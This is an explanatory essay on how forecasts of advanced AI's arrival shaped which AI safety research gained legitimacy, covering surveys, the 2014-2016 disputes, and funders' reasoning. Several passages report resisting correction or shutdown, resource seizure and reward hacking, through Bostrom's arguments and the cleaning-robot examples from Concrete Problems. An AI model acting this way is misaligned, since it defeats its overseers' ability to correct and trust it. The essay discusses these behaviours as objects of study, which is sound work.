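# How forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive affect which AI safety research is taken seriously

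## Timelines, legitimacy and the possible explanations of the divide

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from bias in software that courts and employers already use to the possibility that future systems will escape human control. Researchers disagree about when much more capable AI will arrive, and since the 2010s they have used their forecasts to question the value of one another's work. Work on controlling such systems looks premature, or like a distraction from present harms, if they are many decades away, while work that takes today's systems as given can look irrelevant if they are a few years away. The forecasts may not cause this dispute, because people who disagree about dates often disagree about ethics, evidence and danger too, and a disagreement over any of these can look like one over timelines.

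### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year, most often the median, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the February 2026 forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters. It gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Two people can share a median and still disagree sharply about the next three years, and the early part of the distribution may matter more than its middle to someone choosing a project today.

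A forecast's most likely year, or mode, is also distinct from its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Medians tend to be later than modes in AGI forecasts because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time.

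Forecasts also differ in what they expect to arrive. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in surveys of researchers, has had at least two meanings. A survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The surveys by the research group AI Impacts set a much higher bar, asking when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how such differences affect the forecasts. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, although occupations consist of tasks and the two milestones should on the face of it fall close together.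 Even with the definition fixed, changing how the question was framed moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

Transformative AI is a milestone defined by AI's effects rather than its abilities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, introduced the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such effects can come long after the AI is capable of producing them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it visibly changes productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be shorter this time, but a computer scientist who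 expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 could still both be right.

The median AI safety leader in a February 2026 poll expected AGI by 2033, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) said 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

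### Legitimacy and boundary-work

A subject has legitimacy when the people who control publication, jobs, money and policy treat it as worth serious assessment, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. For example, a reviewer who reads a paper on AI takeover closely and rejects it for a flawed proof still treats the subject as legitimate, unlike one who sends it back unread as science fiction. The signs of legitimacy are fairly easy to observe, and include conferences accepting papers, universities and companies creating posts, funders making grants, and governments inviting people to meetings. These signs don't always appear together, since a rich donor can fund a field whose work no journal will publish.

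The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, named one way subjects lose this standing. Scientists do boundary-work when they credit science with selected characteristics to separate it from something they want to exclude. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that makes an activity scientific, without agreeing on one. Gieryn pointed out that other people settle the matter every day. Schools teach chemistry and not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists and no psychics, and editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. These decisions affect money and careers, so people fight over where to draw the line.

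One of Gieryn's cases is the dispute in early 19th-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The city's anatomists objected that phrenology's claims were too vague to test, that its champion George Combe had religious and political aims, and that he appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and he compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Physiological psychology absorbed some phrenological ideas but still excluded Combe.

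Phrenology was also wrong. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. The anatomists had both professional reasons and good scientific reasons to exclude Combe, and neither set invalidates the other. A case of boundary-work therefore does not show that the excluded side had a valid point.

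Gieryn expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources from rivals by calling them "pseudo" or "amateur", or protect its independence by putting blame elsewhere. He thought that specialties within science also use it against each other, which is the form relevant to AI. He also noticed that scientists describe science differently depending on their opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall called it empirical and useful when arguing with the clergy, and abstract and theoretical when arguing with engineers. An arrival date is well suited to boundary-work because calling a risk "far off" puts it outside serious research without anyone having to find a mistake in the reasoning.

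### The three groups

The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders mainly concerned with loss of control or catastrophe from highly capable AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then gave engineers specific problems to work on, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend. Much of the community's moral outlook comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many in it hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people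 not yet born, is a leading moral priority.

The AI ethics community is mainly concerned with fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and the power of those who build and deploy AI. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see a system that repeats an existing injustice at scale, and ask whose values the objective represented. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequality in pretrial risk software did much to bring the field together. A workshop grew into the field's own conference, which was founded in 2017 and is now called FAccT. In 2021, AI safety had no independent conference and relied on workshops at other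 conferences.

Mainstream machine learning researchers, who build and improve the systems, also run the large conferences, review the papers and fill most of the posts, so the smaller safety and ethics communities have both needed their recognition. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, three of which specialise in ethics, safety or security. Only 6,442 papers, about one in sixteen, concerned safety or ethics, with 2,874 on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. This shows that the two communities mostly work apart, but not why, since people who prove theorems and people who interview benefit claimants would seldom write together even if they agreed.

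### A simple model of the disagreement

A date on its own does not settle whether a risk deserves work now. At least four quantities matter, and a crude model multiplies them:

value of working on the risk now = P × C × S × M

P is the probability that AGI arrives within the period in question. C is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI has arrived. S is the share of that risk the work would remove, and M is the moral weight of the outcome, counted here in lives.

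Suppose Ada thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, and that if it does, there is a 10% chance catastrophe would follow. She believes a certain research programme would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and she counts the eight billion people now alive. In each comparison, Ben differs from her on one factor and agrees on the rest.

| Where Ben differs from Ada | P | C | S | M (lives) | Product |
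|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 10% | 0.01% | 8 billion | 40,000 |
| Later timeline | 5% | 10% | 0.01% | 8 billion | 4,000 |
| Lower conditional risk | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 8 billion | 400 |
| Counts future people as well | 50% | 10% | 0.01% | 8 trillion | 40,000,000 |

The later timeline makes them differ by a factor of 10, and the lower conditional risk by a factor of 100. In the last row, they agree on every probability and differ only in moral weight, by a factor of 1,000, because Ben also counts people who might live later.

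People's choices depend on how each product compares with the alternatives. Suppose Ben could spend his career on another problem worth 10,000 on the same scale. With the later timeline he will choose the other problem, but if news persuades him to raise P from 5% to 50%, his figure rises to Ada's 40,000 and he changes his mind. With the lower conditional risk he would not switch even if he became certain of AGI within twenty years, because his figure would rise only from 400 to 800. He would also stay with the other problem, whatever the forecasts, if he cared enough about present injustice to value it at 100,000, because certainty about AGI would raise the first row only to 80,000. P cannot go above 100%, so a person who already gives AGI even odds can at most double the result by shortening the timeline, while M has no upper limit.

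The model is rough, which affects how it should be used. Its factors are not independent. A short timeline raises P but can lower S, because a theoretical programme that needs fifteen years removes no risk from an AGI that arrives in three. P also depends on the period chosen, and may be high over a century even for someone who thinks it negligible over a decade. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon as a reason to doubt Bostrom's warnings. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Multiplying probabilities by lives is also a moral position. Someone who objects that a few companies and donors are deciding for everyone disagrees about values in a way that is hard to express well with any figure for M.

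### What each explanation predicts

If different timelines cause the divide, shorter forecasts should bring the sides together, as they change Ben's mind in the second row of the table. People who share the same values but hold different timelines should also want different research, because they disagree about P and about how much time the work has to produce results. If values cause the divide, the sides should stay apart as forecasts shorten, and people with the same values should want much the same research whatever their timelines. Forecasts have moved a lot, so these predictions can be tested. As recently as 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about fifty years away.

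A failure of the first prediction would not prove that values are the cause, because there are other possible explanations. The most obvious is disagreement about conditional risk, or how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed. In a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, the physicist Michael Nielsen asked the audience to assume that superhuman AI already exists. Much of the dispute remained even without the question of timelines. Some people expect institutions to deal with new dangers as they arise, as they have with most technologies, while Nielsen fears that such systems would make some cheap and ruinous weapon easy to discover. He quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who called discussion of existential risk "premature", which sounds like a claim about timelines. But LeCun also said that superhuman AI "will be under our control", a claim that doesn't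 depend on when it arrives. If people are divided over conditional risk, shorter forecasts will not change their views, but evidence about how dangerous capable systems are should.

Differing standards of evidence may also explain the divide. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers who spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues conflated four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Only the first two concern time. A researcher may set aside a risk from AGI because nobody can yet test claims about it, and would do so even if AGI were due in five years. If this explanation is right, we would expect opinion to shift when someone demonstrates the problem in an existing system, even if forecasts stay the same. We would also expect conferences to welcome a paper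 on reward hacking in a present-day model and to resist one on the same idea in a future superintelligence.

Institutional and financial interest is the explanation closest to Gieryn's. If it is right, people's positions should follow their employers, funders and professional territory, and the reasons they offer should change with the audience, as Tyndall's did. Nielsen finds this too glib. He observes that many prominent people who worry about existential risk have given up fortunes they could have made building AI, and that the sceptics have a far greater interest in staying alive than in getting rich. This is a fair answer to the charge that people are lying, but a weaker one to the suggestion that companies, universities and donors hire people who already hold convenient beliefs, since that requires no one to be insincere. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training,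 who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk, which is hard to reconcile with a cruder version of the interest explanation.

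## The dispute over whether advanced AI was too distant to study, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines far exceed human abilities in nearly every field. It collected ideas that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others had worked out over the previous decade. Burden and colleagues (2023) retell this history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. A machine can be very good at planning and prediction whatever its goal is, so greater intelligence will not by itself give it humane goals. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. A capable enough machine with a badly specified goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take things that people need. Bostrom's example was a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns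 the Earth into a factory. Telling it to make a million and then stop does not obviously help, since it could never be certain of its count and might use up the planet's resources recounting.

None of these steps depends on when advanced AI will arrive. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the book, the organisers summarised the book as advising readers not to be confident either that human-level AI will take less than thirty years or that it will take more than a hundred.

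### Ng, LeCun and the reply that the danger was too far off

By early 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all warned about AI, and journalists were asking people who built AI systems for their views. Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain project and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known answer in an interview that year, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might overcrowd Mars hundreds of years from now, and pollution there might kill many of them, but nobody could do anything productive about that today. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, though he didn't know, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs. He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when he told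 a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was a milder sceptic. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, he stressed how hard human-level AI would be to build, and the magazine concluded that superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future. He told another interviewer that year that some things are so far out that we can write science fiction about them but have no reason to worry yet. He still favoured designing precautions in advance, even against a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising, but thought there was plenty of time to do so. His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which met before genetic engineering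 was in wide use.

Erik Sofge, who interviewed several researchers for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), concluded that the common thread in their answers was time. He also asked why anyone should listen to Gates when "genuine" AI researchers gave superintelligence a low priority. This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, using experience of building AI systems to separate experts from outsiders. The question was reasonable to ask about Musk and Hawking, but it was a weak objection to Stuart Russell, who shared Bostrom's concern and had co-written the field's standard textbook.

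### The argument, premise by premise

The reply's three premises are that AGI is distant, that work done now cannot help, and that attention to the subject takes time from other valuable work. In the model from the previous section, these are claims about P, S and the value of the alternatives, respectively.

Many of those who wanted the research agreed that AGI was probably distant. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom both expected AGI later than AI scientists tended to. He objected to confidence in either direction, arguing that experts at building AI are not experts at long-term forecasting and that their record at it was mixed at best. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*,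 a 2015 online discussion ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), described MIRI's view as a refusal to assume that we have all the time we need. Allan Dafoe and Russell offered a historical warning in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is far away, but one case can't show how often that happens.

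Ng thought early safety work would be wasted partly because human-level AI was far off, but his better reason was that he believed it would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015. Translation programs, for example, had by then processed nearly all existing parallel English and Chinese text, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. If he was right, safety researchers would be trying to protect people from a machine whose design nobody knew.

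Muehlhauser answered that the work needed to start early because he expected that making smarter-than-human AI safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. If someone in 2014 gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2050 and thought the safety work would take 36 years, they would have even odds of finishing too late even if they started at once. Someone who thought the work would take five years could sensibly wait. The dispute therefore depended at least as much on the length of the safety work as on when AGI would arrive, and nobody had good evidence about that length. Muehlhauser admitted this, writing that the technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might cooperate as it did to protect the ozone layer.

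The comparison with Mars also assumes that problems with advanced AI would develop slowly enough for people to respond, which Bostrom had questioned. Overpopulation builds up gradually and visibly, but he feared a machine that might overtake its makers quickly and then resist correction. Some distant problems also have a present-day version. The host of a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2016), an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pointed out that overpopulation is already an issue on Earth. Solving it here would also help prevent it on Mars.

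Some AI researchers worried that attention to the dangers of advanced AI could harm their field or distract from present dangers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told Popular Science that fear-mongering might turn away investors and students, and that people who believed the claims of extreme danger might target researchers like him. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that concern about superhuman intelligence was obscuring this. For example, a medical program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it has no information about, and people will trust it because it does so well in other cases. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* reproduces Bundy's article at length.

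These worries are arguments against public alarm more than against research. According to the same Popular Science article, Musk had given $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial, while Google had paid $400 million for a single AI company, DeepMind. A gift of Musk's size could hardly deprive the rest of the field of funding. Bundy's point about neglect is harder to dismiss, because newspapers and legislators have limited attention and killer robots attract more of it than faulty diagnoses. But his remedy was to build systems that recognise when they are outside their competence, and safety researchers soon added much the same problem to their list.

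Some sceptics gave reasons that had nothing to do with when advanced AI would arrive. The writer Ramez Naam collected several in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a smart computer need not create its own goals. Michael Littman of Brown University dismissed the idea of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us. Muehlhauser agreed that this was unlikely, but he expected harm as a side effect of a machine using all available resources to pursue a goal that people had given it. This disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be once built, so it would have been just as sharp if everyone had expected AGI within ten years.

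### Two surveys

The dispute over when advanced AI would arrive turned into one over polls. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the weaker sense of matching a typical person at most professions. It also asked them to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

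| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

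The 31% in the final column is the average chance that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share of respondents who expected one. The most-cited authors gave a bad outcome a 21% chance on average, including an 8% chance of existential catastrophe. Across all groups, the median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2075, and 16.5% of respondents said that the chance would never reach 90%.

The sample has obvious weaknesses. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or both authors had organised or hosted, and those groups were more pessimistic than the others. People who thought the subject confused had little reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers.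 Those answers gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three were too few to settle the question. The 29 most-cited authors are probably the best guide to mainstream opinion, and they gave later dates and were less worried than the sample as a whole.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would probably come within decades and might well be bad, so people should study it before it was too late. They also made a more modest argument without dates, which was that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for us. But they led with the forecast, which invited critics to answer with another forecast.

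Etzioni published survey results on the question in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose the next 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

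Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He combined the 54 fellows who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years with the 20 who said it would never arrive, and presented the total, more than 92% of the fellows, as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. Some of the fellows' comments fit that reading. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one who thought superintelligence would most likely take centuries and another who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger.

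Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni's poll did not show that experts were unworried. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom had asked both, and more than half of their most-cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom would have given the same answer, since he thought the medians in his own survey put too little weight on later dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

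They were right that the two sets of dates mostly agree. In the median forecast of the 100 most-cited authors, HLMI had even odds of arriving by 2050, 34 years after 2016, and superintelligence would come later. A researcher who shared that forecast would have ticked "more than 25 years" without disagreeing with Müller and Bostrom.

The 20 fellows who said "never" are harder to reconcile with Dafoe and Russell's claim that the results were entirely consistent. Only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain the gap. People like Dreyfus may also have been more willing to answer Etzioni's single question than a long questionnaire from the Future of Humanity Institute. Etzioni's poll was good evidence that very few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon, and a useful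 corrective to headlines that implied otherwise, but it was not evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting the fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that statements about AI risk should rest on data, that his article had supplied it, that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that time would tell on the rest. He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat". He conceded more to Inverse, saying that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or longer, though not urgent. That timeline is close to Bostrom's. The two disagreed mainly about whether smart machines would have dangerous goals and how early safety work had to start. Ng did have a different timeline, of hundreds or thousands of years.

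### How safety research gained ground anyway

In January 2015, while the magazines were running their rebuttals, many of the people quoted on opposite sides signed the same open letter. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reported that week that the letter came out of a private conference organised by the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now lists LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni as signatories, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

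They could all sign because signing committed them to few beliefs. The letter contains no forecast and no mention of extinction. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its impact would probably grow, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called research to that end "timely", citing progress that had already happened. Even *Popular Science*'s *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the text remarkably even-handed and blamed headline writers for turning it into a warning of doom. When *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor noted nearly 7,000 signatures, many of them from AAAI fellows, the group that Etzioni would poll a year later.

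Musk gave the institute $10 million around the time of the letter, and in July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects. By the end of 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI had begun safety work, Berkeley had a Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a focus area.

The letter established that the subject was respectable without telling a machine learning researcher what to do on Monday morning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied that. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Chris Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical and speculative, and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. The paper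 is about accidents, which the authors define as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed AI systems. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
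- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but should never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The discussion of side effects shows what work on such a problem involves. Designers can't list everything the robot must leave alone, so they might penalise any change by reducing its reward according to how far the room is from its initial state. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Designers would then have to define "doing nothing" for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

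Another approach is to penalise an agent's influence. One measure of influence from information theory is empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can convey about the state of the world that follows. Amodei and colleagues point out that this measure is misleading in important cases. An agent that can only choose whether to press one button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes.

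None of this research required AGI, and all of it might matter more as AI improved. The paper answered Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, without contradicting his timeline. It also fits the explanation that standards of evidence, more than forecast dates, kept mainstream researchers away. Researchers could take up reward hacking without revising their forecasts because they could now run experiments on it. However, new money and the prestige of Google and OpenAI arrived at about the same time and may also have drawn researchers in.

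### What the new framing left out

Amodei and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems* that nobody needs extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents to discuss accidents productively, and that such scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative discussion. Without those scenarios, the safety community lost its argument about scale. Bostrom had put AI ahead of other problems because it might end humanity's future, whereas a robot that breaks vases calls only for good engineering. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still think existential risk was nonsense. Technical safety research gained legitimacy, but the claim that AI might end humanity's future, which had motivated many of the researchers, gained much less.

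"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also left out some earlier concerns about advanced AI. Bostrom's central worry was a machine that understands its situation well enough to work against the people who would correct it. The paper's example of a cleaning robot may hide a mess, but it does not plan for what its owners will do when they find out. The paper mentions whether an AI would let people shut it down as an interesting problem in its own right, but does not include it among its five main problems. A method that works on systems weaker than their overseers may also fail on stronger ones, and experiments on the systems of 2016 could not reveal that. Framing the problems as "accidents" assumes that the designer's goal was good, which leaves out deliberate misuse and who gets to choose the goal. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and policy, but they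 left it to others.

The trade was probably still a good one. The field had almost no experiments and badly needed some, and *Concrete Problems* did predict that the problems would grow with the technology. Safety researchers also widened the agenda again as systems improved. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 roadmap by Dan Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, put monitoring AI systems for hazards and steering their behavior under separate headings, and added the hazards of deployment. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. But the research had become acceptable without anyone settling how dangerous AGI would be or when it would come, and people argued about both again once there was more money to allocate.

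### The early forecasts in 2026

No system had met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence by March 2026, so the AAAI fellows, none of whom predicted it within ten years, were right on that point. Only six of them chose the period of 10 to 25 years, which runs from 2026 to 2041. The Metaculus median for AGI, 2033, now falls in the middle of that period. "More than 25 years" therefore no longer looks like the cautious answer, although AGI is a less demanding standard than superintelligence and the majority who chose that answer may still be right.

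Ng's estimate of hundreds of years has proved the least accurate. It is far from even the 2050 median that the Forecasting Research Institute found among experts. In April 2017, LeCun was still saying that machines were decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*), and an arrival in the late 2030s would prove him right. He later admitted to Time that the success of large language models had surprised people in the field, including him. Bostrom and Muehlhauser were less prescient than one might expect, since they thought in 2014 that the surveyed scientists' dates were, if anything, too early.

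## How one funder's forecast turned into grants

Open Philanthropy has funded more AI safety research than any other donor. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its staff have published many of their forecasts and the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can examine how much the predicted arrival date of advanced AI affected its grants.

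### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky writes that he already accepted several of MIRI's premises when he met its supporters in 2007. It seemed to him that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could transform society, and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. He held back mainly because nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down.

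In 2012 he published his best guess at the missing counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts on the world to achieve a goal. He thought it could instead be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. He also thought MIRI's staff overrated themselves, because they saw a real possibility of building AGI on their own, well before anyone else. In his account of these years, he barely mentions how soon AGI might arrive, although he separately doubted that work done so far in advance could help.

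Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns. He expected the field to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, but Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Reports from the conference behind the 2015 open letter convinced him that the field had no unstated counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

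Karnofsky also had other reasons to take the risk more seriously. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, made agents look easier to build than tools. MIRI improved its operations, and he came to trust the effective altruism community more. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real, before he changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come. That second change happened over the course of the year, and he writes that it raised the appeal of the cause "further". He had earlier treated experts' silence as evidence against the risk, which is a sensible shortcut for someone who can't judge the arguments himself, but he stopped after finding out why they were silent.

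### At least 10% by 2036

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident of that figure, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. His definition of transformative AI was broader than AGI. It included AI that could do the work of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology, AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at about the cost of human workers, and surveillance or weapons with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

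He gave little weight to surveys. The most useful was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the 100 most-cited AI authors, whose median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young machine learning researchers who were also his friends and were about to publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They drew up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not, and three other early-career researchers helped them refine it.

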